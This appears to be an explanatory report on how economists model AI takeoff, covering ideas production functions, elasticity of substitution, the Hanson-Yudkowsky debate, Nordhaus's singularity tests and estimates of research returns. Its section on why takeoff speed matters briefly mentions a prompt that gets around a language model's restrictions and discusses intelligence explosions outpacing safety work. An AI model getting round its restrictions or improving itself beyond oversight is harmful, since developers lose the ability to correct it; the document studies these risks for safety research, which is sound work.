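# Economists in AI safety: growth models, forecasting, labor research and governance

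## The questions economists took up and the tools they brought

AI safety is the study of how advanced AI could cause large-scale harm and how to prevent it. Computer scientists, philosophers and forecasters built most of the field. People trained in economics have joined them since about 2020, and much faster since 2025, bringing growth models, estimates of research productivity, surveys, and studies of work. Some of them now work for AI companies.

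Two questions drew economists to AI safety. The first concerns *timelines*, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The second concerns *takeoff*, the course and speed of AI progress once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The level used in timelines varies by author, but it is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a skilled human, and sometimes *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines transformative AI more narrowly, as AI that lets machines replace workers closely enough to drive growth on their own.

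People can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about takeoff, or how quickly the world changes afterward. According to the forum essay *Not all short timelines are created equal*, debates about catastrophic risk a decade ago often centered on whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a hundred, but now even people who doubt the risk often expect AGI within ten years. The essay attributes much of the remaining disagreement to takeoff, because many of the doubters expect a long gap between AGI and a transformed world.

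### Why speed matters for safety

*Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI risk* contrasts slow and fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, powerful AI arrives gradually, so many problems of alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend) will show up first in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who already worry about it will have to do most of the research. The French safety center CeSIA gives the example of someone finding a prompt that gets around a language model's restrictions. The developer can patch the flaw in the next version, but this only works if that version comes before the serious damage.

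Another question is whether safety work could keep pace. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, expects a feedback loop in AI research to speed up the creation of risks more than their reduction. Capabilities would advance faster than technical safety research, deliberation inside the company and public understanding of events. Each release would also be a bigger jump in capability, removing the chance to learn from the harm done by intermediate systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, think the gap would depend on the field. In computer security, attack and defense could both move at the speed of software. In biology, AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer every dose of a vaccine. They also acknowledge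 that AI could speed up safety research, so it would not necessarily fall behind in a fast takeoff.

Companies have raised this worry too. According to Scientific American, Anthropic said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that alignment research can keep up.

Anthropic's concern was *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems contribute to the design of better AI systems. Authors differ on how much AI must contribute before the term applies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, a point the company said it had not reached. Ord uses it for everything from slight help to human researchers up to AI doing all the work. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, find the usage so inconsistent that they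 instead ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. If better software alone can sustain the acceleration, with the stock of chips and human researchers fixed, the result is a *software intelligence explosion*.

### Who counts as an economist

In this report, an economist is someone with graduate training in economics or an academic post in it. Anton Korinek, of the economics department at the University of Virginia, clearly qualifies, but several people who built well-known "economic" models don't. Tom Davidson, who wrote a series of reports on timelines, takeoff and explosive growth, has a master's degree in physics and philosophy, according to Forethought's profile *Tom Davidson*. David Roodman, who studied the path of the human economy over millennia, has a mathematics degree from Harvard, according to Coefficient Giving's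 profile *David Roodman*, and Ord is a philosopher.

Economists' methods spread early and widely in AI safety, separately from the economists themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper about safety engineering, bases part of its case for preparing for very rapid progress on a growth model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Many people used that model before any economist joined them, and hiring economists does not by itself put it into use.

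### How research effort becomes technology

Jones's model treats research a little like a factory, with effort going in and better technology coming out. Its core is an *ideas production function*, which nearly all the economic models of takeoff share in some form:

dA/dt = R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. In work on AI, it usually means software efficiency, or how much a given stock of chips can accomplish. The left side, dA/dt, is the rate at which A improves, and R is research effort, such as the number of researchers.

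The exponent λ measures how the pace of progress depends on the number of researchers working at once. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace. At λ = 0.5, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. Economists call this "stepping on toes".

The exponent β measures *diminishing returns to research*. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, R^λ A^(−β). With β = 1 and a fixed research staff, every doubling of A halves the growth rate; a larger β cuts it further. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that returns diminish because each idea can only be found once, and that AI research has already used up some easy gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data. Economists have measured β in many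 industries and found it positive.

A positive β makes this a *semi-endogenous growth model*, in which steady progress requires ever more research effort. In the long run, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. If λ/β is one half and the research workforce grows 4 percent a year, technology grows 2 percent a year. If the workforce stops growing, the growth rate of technology falls toward zero. The ratio λ/β, called the *return to research*, equals the number of times technology doubles on a steady path when cumulative research effort doubles.

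Now let AI do all the research. The workforce consists of copies of the AI, and a fixed stock of chips C can run more copies as the software gets more efficient. Effort becomes R = C × A. Put that into the equation:

dA/dt = C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now C^λ A^(λ−β). Better software adds researchers but also makes the next improvement harder to find. Full automation therefore leads to acceleration only if the first effect is stronger, which requires λ/β to exceed 1. If λ/β is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

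*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the race with a toy example. One AI writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write the six, four AIs need four and a half months to write the eighteen, and progress fizzles out. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish it in a month and a half, which is faster than the first doubling.

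The table below does the same with the equation, starting from a doubling time of six months and setting λ = 1. This makes β 0.83 when λ/β is 1.2, and 1.25 when λ/β is 0.8. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, or 89 percent as long in the first case and 119 percent in the second.

| Doubling of A | Months needed, λ/β = 1.2 | Total months | Months needed, λ/β = 0.8 | Total months |
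|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 5.3 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 13.1 |
| 3rd | 4.8 | 16.1 | 8.5 | 21.6 |
| 4th | 4.2 | 20.4 | 10.1 | 31.7 |
| 5th | 3.8 | 24.1 | 12.0 | 43.7 |
| 6th | 3.4 | 27.5 | 14.3 | 58.0 |
| 7th | 3.0 | 30.5 | 17.0 | 75.0 |

Seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, take two and a half years in one case and more than six in the other. If the faster case continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 55 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would actually happen; the usual view is that the equation stops matching reality some time before then. Chan and colleagues add that λ/β must eventually drop below 1 as AI nears computational and physical limits, though nobody knows how far off those limits are.

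Progress can still be fast when the ratio is below 1. With λ/β at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, Eth and Davidson get a roughly thirtyfold improvement in a bit under a year. The pace also depends on λ itself. At λ = 0.5, each doubling takes 94 and 109 percent as long as the last for the two ratios in the table, respectively, which is much closer to plain exponential growth.

A deeper worry is that R is a single number, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli points out that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord similarly objects that a model in which A means efficiency describes an explosion of labor, with more workers but no smarter ones. Ord still regards this model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers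 could also choose to work on making AI more intelligent.

### Tasks and substitution

All of this assumes that AI does every part of research. For the long period in which it does only some parts, economists use the *task-based model*, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines, and automation moves tasks from people to machines. In laundry, for example, machines took over the washing and then the drying, which left people more time for sorting, ironing and folding. Trammell and Korinek show the same effect in a whole economy, where each halving of the share of tasks that only people can do doubles the labor that goes into each remaining one. If there are enough machines, this kind of automation makes human work more valuable, at least until machines can do nearly everything.

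How much the remaining tasks hold things up depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. It appears in the constant-elasticity production function, here with machines K, workers L and a weight a between 0 and 1:

Y = [a K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is below 1, the inner exponents are negative, so adding machines shrinks the machine term toward zero and output depends on the scarce input, labor. When σ is above 1, the exponents are positive, and adding more of the abundant input can raise output without limit.

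If a delivery firm in which vans and drivers are equally weighted increases its fleet tenfold and hires nobody, its deliveries rise to 1.8 times their old level at σ = 0.5 and to 4.3 times at σ = 2. Ordinary vans need drivers, so the firm has a low σ. Self-driving vans would raise it above 1.

Trammell and Korinek put σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, at no more than 1 in today's economy, and they define transformative AI as AI that raises it above 1. Machines could then build more machines without being limited by the supply of workers. If the machines also kept improving at this, the result would be *explosive growth*, which strictly means growth whose rate keeps rising. Some authors use the term more loosely for growth about ten times today's rate. The *labor share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, would fall toward zero. Wages are harder to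 predict, because a shrinking share of an enormous income can still be a large sum.

The same reasoning applies inside an AI laboratory. A *bottleneck*, or *weak link*, is a task or input that nobody can speed up and that therefore limits overall progress. Chan and colleagues name several possible bottlenecks: computing power for experiments, training data, tasks that are hard to automate, and training runs that can last three months or more. When σ is well below 1, one of these could hold back a laboratory with millions of automated researchers, and economists have argued at length over how low the limit would be.

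### Other ways of arguing

People debated takeoff long before they had these equations, and many still do without them. Some people argue from the nature of intelligence. In the best-known argument of this kind, I. J. Good claimed in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion." Cunningham and colleagues reply that this need not happen if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough or a bottleneck breaks the feedback loop.

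Other forecasts start from hardware trends. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes one of them, Open Philanthropy's Biological Anchors, which compared the growth of computing power for training with the amount that human-level AI might need. It arrived at a date of around 2050, later revised to about 2040. This method produces a timeline but reveals little about takeoff, because it doesn't include AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's later model added that feedback loop.

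Benchmarks offer a third starting point. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled human would need. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* assumes that this length doubles every six months and that the share of tasks with at least a given length is roughly inversely proportional to that length. The share of tasks that AI cannot yet do then halves every six months, and an industry goes from half automated to about 97 percent in two years. The essay calls this pace extremely aggressive because the calculation ignores how slowly firms adopt what is technically possible.

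The same essay notes that the benchmark trend rests on exponential growth in computing power, staff and investment, and it leaves open whether AI doing AI research would steepen the trend line or only keep it straight. The trend line can't settle that question. The ideas production function separates the growth in inputs from what those inputs achieve, so economists can use it to ask what happens when the number of chips stops growing and the number of AI systems doing research starts to grow. Chan and colleagues point out, however, that economists have checked the equations behind the answer against growth of only a few percent a year.

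## Machine intelligence in economics before 2014

In 1960 Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that in well under twenty-five years machines would be technically able to replace people in every function of an organization. He did not expect mass unemployment, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person, and he thought people would keep the work in which their comparative advantage was greatest. His date was wrong, but in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (1998) Robin Hanson still cited him for the standard economic view that machines would continue to complement workers indefinitely.

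### Good's missing premise

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

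Good's argument establishes that a better machine would follow, but not how much better it would be. An explosion requires the further premise that each gain in design ability leads to another of about the same proportion, without taking ever longer. Suppose the first machine is 10 percent better than its human designers. If every generation improves on the last by 10 percent, twenty-five generations bring a more than tenfold gain. If each gain is half the size of the one before, the machines never get more than about 21 percent better than the human designers. Good's argument is consistent with both cases. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis," and economists gave their most direct formal answer in 2026.

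### Hanson on wages and growth

Machines had mostly raised the demand for workers since the early nineteenth century, yet many computer scientists expected future machines to replace them. Hanson, who went on to teach economics at George Mason University, argued that a computer does both. It replaces the person in one job and makes every other job more valuable, so wages rise as long as people still do most of the other jobs.

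His simplest model is a production function:

Y = A L^a K^b M^c, with L = H + U

Y is output, A is general technology, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, including education. Labor L is the sum of human workers H and machines U that can do a person's work, which makes the two perfect substitutes. While such machines are too expensive to be worth building, wages rise with output per person. Once they are cheap enough, competition ties wages to the cost of a machine worker, and wages fall along with computer prices.

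Hanson assumed a constant interest rate and derived the steady growth rate of output (g) in terms of the growth rate of general technology (g_A), human population growth (g_H) and the rate at which computer prices fall (p).

Before machine workers: g = (g_A + a g_H + c p) / (1 − b − c)

After machine workers: g = (g_A + (a + c) p) / (1 − a − b − c)

He set a at 0.25, b at 0.5 and c at 0.02, with population growing 1.5 percent a year, technology improving 1 percent a year and computer prices halving every two years. Growth then jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The numerator rises fivefold because cheaper computers now make labor cheaper too, and the denominator halves because the economy can now manufacture its own workers.

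Nearly all of this depends on falling computer prices. If p were zero, the second equation would give growth of about 4 percent a year, no faster than before. Hanson took the price trend from history and assumed it would continue unchanged in an economy growing ten times as fast.

The wage forecast is more sensitive to the model's assumptions than the growth forecast. In the basic model, wages halve roughly every two years and might fall below subsistence, although people could still grow rich if they kept a fixed share of the capital. If customers insist on being served by a human in some jobs, so that the exponent on human labor falls to 0.05 instead of zero, the economy still doubles every 27 months, but wages rise with output.

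The basic model also assumes that machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson therefore built a version with a continuum of jobs, ordered by how much better people are than computers at each. Computers do the jobs with the smallest human advantage first, then those where it is larger. The end state is much the same as in the basic model, and the transition can still be quick. If computer prices halve every two years, output per person grows 22 percent a year, and the human advantage is three times as large at the 75th percentile job as at the 25th, computers could go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years.

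Hanson considered these estimates conservative because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate however fast the economy grows. He also tried a variant in which production experience improves technology. In that variant, lowering the exponent on human labor from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerates without limit. A forecast this sensitive to the exponent is of little use, and Hanson kept to the simpler model.

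### Growth eras and the next doubling time

Hanson's other early paper, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), examined the history of growth without modeling its mechanisms. Hanson used 54 estimates of world output going back two million years, and Open Philanthropy credits the paper as the first study of economic output, rather than population, over such a long span. He fitted the estimates in two ways. One fit adds up several exponential curves, and the other, which he preferred, combines them with a constant-elasticity formula that lets one era blend gradually into the next.

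| Growth era | Doubling time, simple sum | Starts to dominate | Doubling time, blended eras | Starts to dominate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the blended fit, the economy's doubling time fell by a factor of about 250 from hunting to farming and about 140 from farming to industry. With another speedup of that size, the economy would double every one to two weeks. The simple sum gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. Hanson's dates for the next era ranged from 2067 to 2120 under one rule for how long an era lasts. Under another rule, two of the three dates had already passed.

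Two speedups are very little to extrapolate from. Hanson sometimes added a third by treating 550 million years of animal brain growth as an era, though he acknowledged that brain size isn't directly comparable to output. The early figures are also mostly population estimates converted into output, and in *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor." His estimate of the next doubling time also changed a lot. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, his mailing-list post from June 1998, put it between one month and four years. By the 2000 revision it was about two weeks, and the final abstract gives "days, not years," with the caution that history only "weakly suggests" it.

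Hanson tested the method by fitting both models to data up to 1900 and forecasting the twentieth century. Output grew 37-fold. The simple sum forecast 35-fold growth, but the blended version, which he preferred, forecast 22-fold. The blended version's equation also implies world growth of about 5.5 percent a year around 2020, halfway through the transition to the industrial rate, but actual growth in the late 2010s was about 3 percent.

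It isn't clear that history divides into eras. *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that growth accelerated continuously instead. Hanson had tried one such curve, which reached infinity in 2004 and fitted much worse, but researchers at Open Philanthropy later returned to the idea with better statistics. A commenter on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objects that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never systematically addressed how to measure goodness of fit.

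### One project or the whole economy

In 2008 Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), on the blog they shared. MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013); "foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. Both expected AI to transform the economy, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. If it could, its AI's goals would largely decide the future.

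Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the results secret and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan, but Hanson thought a real team had already come close to trying it. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team spent years doing this, and in 1968 it showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s.

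The team had the key insights, but Hanson argued that good tools also need thousands of small ones, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users. A secretive project gives up most of them. Firms also copy one another, buy each other's inputs and adopt common standards, which shrinks a leader's advantage. He accepted that some leads had been overwhelming, since our form of life seems to have wiped out every other. But farming and industry spread much more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily.

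Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had left the most important input, the human brain, as it was. He saw the same limit throughout history. Natural selection produced better animals with hardly any change in how selection itself worked, and scientists produced better technology with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI able to rewrite its own code would become a better designer with each improvement. Past growth curves came from a world in which the designer stayed the same, so Yudkowsky saw no reason to extend them to self-improving AI.

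Hanson argued that if changes to the designer matter most, they should line up with the biggest jumps in growth in the historical record. Yet the arrival of humans, farming and industry raised growth rates by similar factors, and he found it implausible that writing had caused farming or that scientific thinking alone had caused industry. He added that an AI able to change its own design might not know which changes would help.

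Yudkowsky answered that growth in output or population is a poor measure of better design. A wolf that burns 10 percent more energy to hunt 20 percent better will replace its rivals, but the same land may then support fewer wolves. Hanson asked what data could support Yudkowsky's confidence if the historical record couldn't. Yudkowsky said he needed much less precision than someone forecasting a doubling time, because he was only asking whether the curves would fall in the narrow range that allows a smooth takeoff.

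Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, returned to the question of leaks and offered a counterexample to Hanson's trading economy. Human ancestors pulled steadily away from chimpanzees because their genetic improvements never reached the chimpanzee gene pool. AI projects with incompatible designs might also be unable to use one another's advances. But a species barrier is much harder to cross than a software one, and Yudkowsky conceded that open-source chess programs had improved faster by sharing code. He still expected a single project to win, but allowed that a world of many trading AIs was "not completely unthinkable."

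Hanson had more evidence, but none of his cases involved tools that did the inventing themselves, which was the point in dispute. The answer depends on how much of an AI project's progress comes from its own AI rather than from outside, and on how quickly its discoveries spread. Neither side had an estimate of either quantity.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a researchable question by asking how much additional mental work an AI gets back when it puts its mental work into faster, larger or better-designed minds. He compared this return to k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in a nuclear reactor. If k is below 1, improvement dies out. If it is slightly above 1, the result looks like ordinary economic growth, perhaps at a faster rate. If it is far above 1, the result is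 an intelligence explosion.

The speed of growth also depends on the delay before reinvestment. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes, because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that improves by rewriting its code can reinvest almost immediately, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait for the factory to be built.

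Yudkowsky didn't think past trends could settle the size of the return. He drew on the economist Robert Lucas, who had warned in 1976 that a statistical pattern can break down when policy changes, because people change the behavior that produced it. Yudkowsky applied the warning to Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If human researchers doubled computing speed in 18 months, and researchers then ran on those faster computers, the next doubling would take 9 months and the one after that 4.5, so speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He didn't believe that figure, but he thought faster researchers would make progress faster than the old trend.

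Yudkowsky had a similar complaint about Hanson's economy of copied minds, which grows by adding workers. He expected larger and faster minds to be worth more than additional ones, and better-designed minds to be worth the most. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model doesn't mean the modeler considers it negligible.

Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came mostly from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so brains apparently didn't become drastically harder to improve. This is weak support, because elapsed time is a crude measure of evolutionary effort and what is easy for natural selection may be hard for an engineer, though Yudkowsky argued that engineers would generally have an easier time. He also listed evidence against high returns, such as the exponential growth in scientific papers without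 any obvious speedup in progress.

Yudkowsky had no estimate of k. He proposed writing each side's position as a set of growth curves, discarding those inconsistent with the historical record and working out what the rest imply, but he left that work to others. He expected it to answer a few yes-or-no questions, including whether there would be an intelligence explosion, where he expected the answer to be yes. He doubted that it could predict when one would happen, since his median date and that of his colleague Carl Shulman were 45 years apart. He also saw no way to find out how the value of smarter researchers compares with that of a thousand times more computing power, or what an AI project would look like just before an intelligence explosion.

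Charles Jones's 1995 growth model already contained an equation for the returns to research effort, but Yudkowsky's references don't include it. MIRI was willing to consider funding someone to do the formal work, and it listed experience with mathematical economics first among the qualifications.

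## Growth theorists test the idea of a singularity, 2015 to 2020

In September 2015 William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, circulated a paper on whether a "singularity" was approaching. Computer scientists and futurists had used the word loosely for a point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Nordhaus defined it as economic growth of more than 20 percent a year, which economists could check. He revised the paper in 2017, and a journal of the American Economic Association published it in 2021.

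### Six signs of a singularity

Better computers don't necessarily speed up economic growth, because production also needs labor, energy and materials. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argued that the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else. Growth accelerates only if this elasticity is above 1, because production then shifts toward computers, which help make more computers.

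In one simulation he held labor constant, let capital become 10 percent more productive every year and set σ at 1.25. Growth went off the chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing 200 percent a year, even though almost all income went to the owners of capital. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that growth explodes in this simulation although innovation never speeds up.

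Consumers could cause a milder speedup by moving their spending toward the goods that get cheaper fastest. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of US spending since 1929 and found a slight shift the other way, which lowered annual growth by about 0.1 percentage points. He proposed six tests for production.

| Sign of a singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labor above 1 | Close to 1, and hard to tell apart from it | Ambiguous |
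| Productivity growth speeding up | Peaked in the 1950s; 1.0 percent a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rising | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but about a century away |
| Capital growing ever faster relative to output | Ratio falling slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becoming a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly through intellectual property; the computer share had recently fallen | Positive, but more than a century away |
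| Productivity growth that official statistics miss | No broad acceleration outside information technology | Negative |

Nordhaus got the dates by extending the two positive trends in a straight line to 80 percent, the capital share at which growth passes 20 percent a year in his simulation. He called such projections primitive. Straight-line projections are especially unreliable for a process that is supposed to accelerate.

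The tests also measure whether machines are replacing labor across the whole economy, so AI that sped up research inside a few laboratories would barely affect the results at first. Trammell and Korinek argue that if a singularity starts in research, the theory predicts little warning in ordinary economic data, so the lack of a warning can't rule it out.

More recent data look much the same, with one apparent exception. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which Trammell helps run, follows three of Nordhaus's six signs along with other indicators. In July 2026 the lab saw no decisive evidence of a transformation overall. It rated productivity growth as neutral, information capital as mild to strong evidence, depending on the measure, and the capital share as strong evidence. The lab simulates how far each indicator would normally stray from its 2010 level, and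 rates the evidence as strong if the indicator is in the highest 5 percent of that range. An indicator can therefore earn the top rating just by continuing an old upward trend, and the lab's own note describes the capital share this way.

Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics drew a bolder conclusion from the data. Output in information and communication industries was rising while employment there fell, which he took to mean that AI was already contributing a lot to productivity (quoted in Fortune, 2026). AI could be raising productivity in that one sector without the gain showing up in the national figures.

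Nordhaus's fourth test counted a falling ratio of capital to output as evidence against a singularity. The lab dropped it because it is unclear whether a singularity would raise or lower that ratio. Capital might build up before it raises output much, which would raise the ratio. But in an economy that grows mainly by adding machines, each machine would probably produce more and more, so the ratio would fall.

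### Automating goods, then ideas

Nordhaus took the pace of innovation as given. In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, asked what happens when machines also do the innovating. They began with an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which machines do a share m of all tasks and σ equals 1:

Y = A K^m L^(1−m)

Output per person grows at g/(1−m) in the long run, where g is the growth rate of A, because part of any extra output becomes new machines that produce still more. If A grows 1 percent a year, raising m from a third to a half raises growth from 1.5 to 2 percent. It also raises capital's share of income from a third to a half. But two centuries of automation did not have these effects. For most of the twentieth century, US growth and the capital share were both fairly stable.

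Aghion and colleagues could reproduce that stability by setting σ below 1, so that every task is essential. Output becomes

Y = A F(BK, CL), with B = m^(−1/(1−σ)) and C = (1−m)^(−1/(1−σ))

where F is the constant-elasticity formula without its weights. As m rises, C rises because workers crowd into fewer tasks, and B falls because the same machines must cover more. At σ = 0.5, C is 1/(1−m)². If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks every year, effective labor grows about 2 percent a year, and so, eventually, does output. In a simulation with 2 percent growth of this kind, machines end up doing nearly every task, yet workers still earn about two-thirds of all income.

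The reason is *Baumol's cost disease*. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services, where productivity grows slowly, take up more of it. Automated goods get so cheap that people spend little on them, and most spending goes to work people still have to do. Growth is then limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones later gave the example of desktop computers, which have 100 million times more transistors than in the 1970s, though their owners aren't 100 million times more productive.

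This outcome requires automation to be slow enough for investment to keep up. If automation outpaces investment, machines become the scarce input and capital's share of income can rise to 100 percent.

The same model works for research, with researchers in place of workers. If laboratories automate some research tasks and then stop, technology gets a one-time boost, but its long-run growth rate doesn't change, because the researchers are still the bottleneck. If they automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, the growth rate of technology with λ = 1 is

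g_A = (g_C + g_S) / β

Here g_S is the growth rate of the number of researchers, and g_C is the growth in each researcher's effectiveness as research tasks are automated. Jones's 1995 model has only the g_S term. With g_C added, technology can keep growing even if the number of researchers is fixed, though still at a steady rate.

A growth explosion usually requires complete automation. Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types. In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit but remains finite on any given date. In Type II, output becomes infinite by a particular date.

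Complete automation of goods production leads to a Type I singularity. Output is Y = AK, and its growth rate is g + sA minus depreciation, where s is the share of output that people invest. As long as technology improves, the growth rate keeps climbing.

Fully automating research can produce a Type II explosion even if making goods still takes workers. Machines replace researchers in the ideas production function, which becomes dA/dt = K A^(1−β). Capital grows roughly in line with technology, and substituting A for K gives dA/dt = A^(2−β). If β is below 1, A becomes infinite after 1/((1−β) × the initial growth rate) years. With β at 0.5 and growth starting at 2 percent a year, that takes a century. If β is above 1, there is no explosion. The requirement that β be below 1 matches the familiar condition that λ/β must exceed 1, except that here the extra researchers come from investing in more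 machines instead of running better software on a fixed stock of chips.

There is also a case in which partial automation is enough. It needs σ to equal 1 in both goods production and research. If machines do a share m of goods tasks and a share r of research tasks, a Type II explosion follows when

r / (1−m) > β

If β is 1 and the shares are equal, the threshold is half of all tasks. But when σ is below 1, no fixed share of tasks below 100 percent is enough.

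This is less reassuring than it sounds, because bottlenecks can rule out infinite growth and still allow an enormous increase in output. At σ = 0.5, increasing the automated share of goods tasks from half to 99 percent raises C from 4 to 10,000. With enough machines, output could rise up to 2,500-fold before the last 1 percent of tasks stopped it.

### Measuring how much harder ideas get

So a great deal depends on β, and Charles Jones also helped produce the best-known estimates of it. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, so dividing the growth rate by the number of researchers gives research productivity. They tracked it for the whole economy and for particular industries, products and firms. The narrower cases matter because research productivity in the whole economy could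 appear to fall simply because researchers had spread out over more products.

Research productivity fell almost everywhere they looked. Doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, according to figures quoted by Conversable Economist (2020). The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) gives the annual decline in research productivity as 6.8 percent.

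With λ = 1, research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), so β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. Chip density doubled about every two years, which is roughly 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Dividing the 6.8 percent annual decline in research productivity by 35 percent gives a β of about 0.2 for chips. For the whole economy, where technology improves much more slowly, β is about 3.1.

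By this measure, diminishing returns are very mild for chips, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip makers need about 15 percent more researchers after each doubling of density to keep up the same pace, while the economy as a whole needs more than eight times as many after each doubling of its technology.

The return to research, λ/β, is about one-third for the economy and about 5 for chips. The value for chips is high enough for fully automated research to speed itself up and cause an explosion, but the value for the economy is not. When only some tasks are automated, with equal shares and σ = 1, the threshold is 76 percent of tasks using the economy's β and only 17 percent using the β for chips. It isn't obvious which figure AI research should resemble. In 2026, economists derived a condition for explosive growth that builds on this kind of estimate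 for both chips and software.

Both estimates are uncertain. Trammell and Korinek note that the data determine only the ratio λ/β, so λ and β could both be small or both be large. The figure for chips also assumes that chip research got no help from discoveries in other industries. The economy-wide figure may be too low for AI, because the research workforce grew partly by taking in less able people, while a laboratory can copy its best AI model. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu that correcting for the decline in researchers' average ability raises λ/β from one-third to about three-fifths, which is still below 1.

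### Production, research or both

The Global Priorities Institute at Oxford issued the first version of Trammell and Korinek's review in 2020, and the two economists last revised it in September 2025. The review puts these models and many others into one framework. Trammell and Korinek don't say how likely any scenario is. The table gives their main long-run results, assuming that technology keeps improving.

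| What machines automate | Growth | Labor share | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production, as close but imperfect substitutes for workers | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Rise very fast |
| Production, as perfect substitutes | Keeps accelerating | Falls toward zero | Stagnate |
| Production, as perfect substitutes, with limited natural resources | Much faster, but steady | Falls toward zero | Fall toward zero |
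| Research only, λ/β below 1 | Somewhat faster | Probably stays above zero | Rise with output if the labor share holds |
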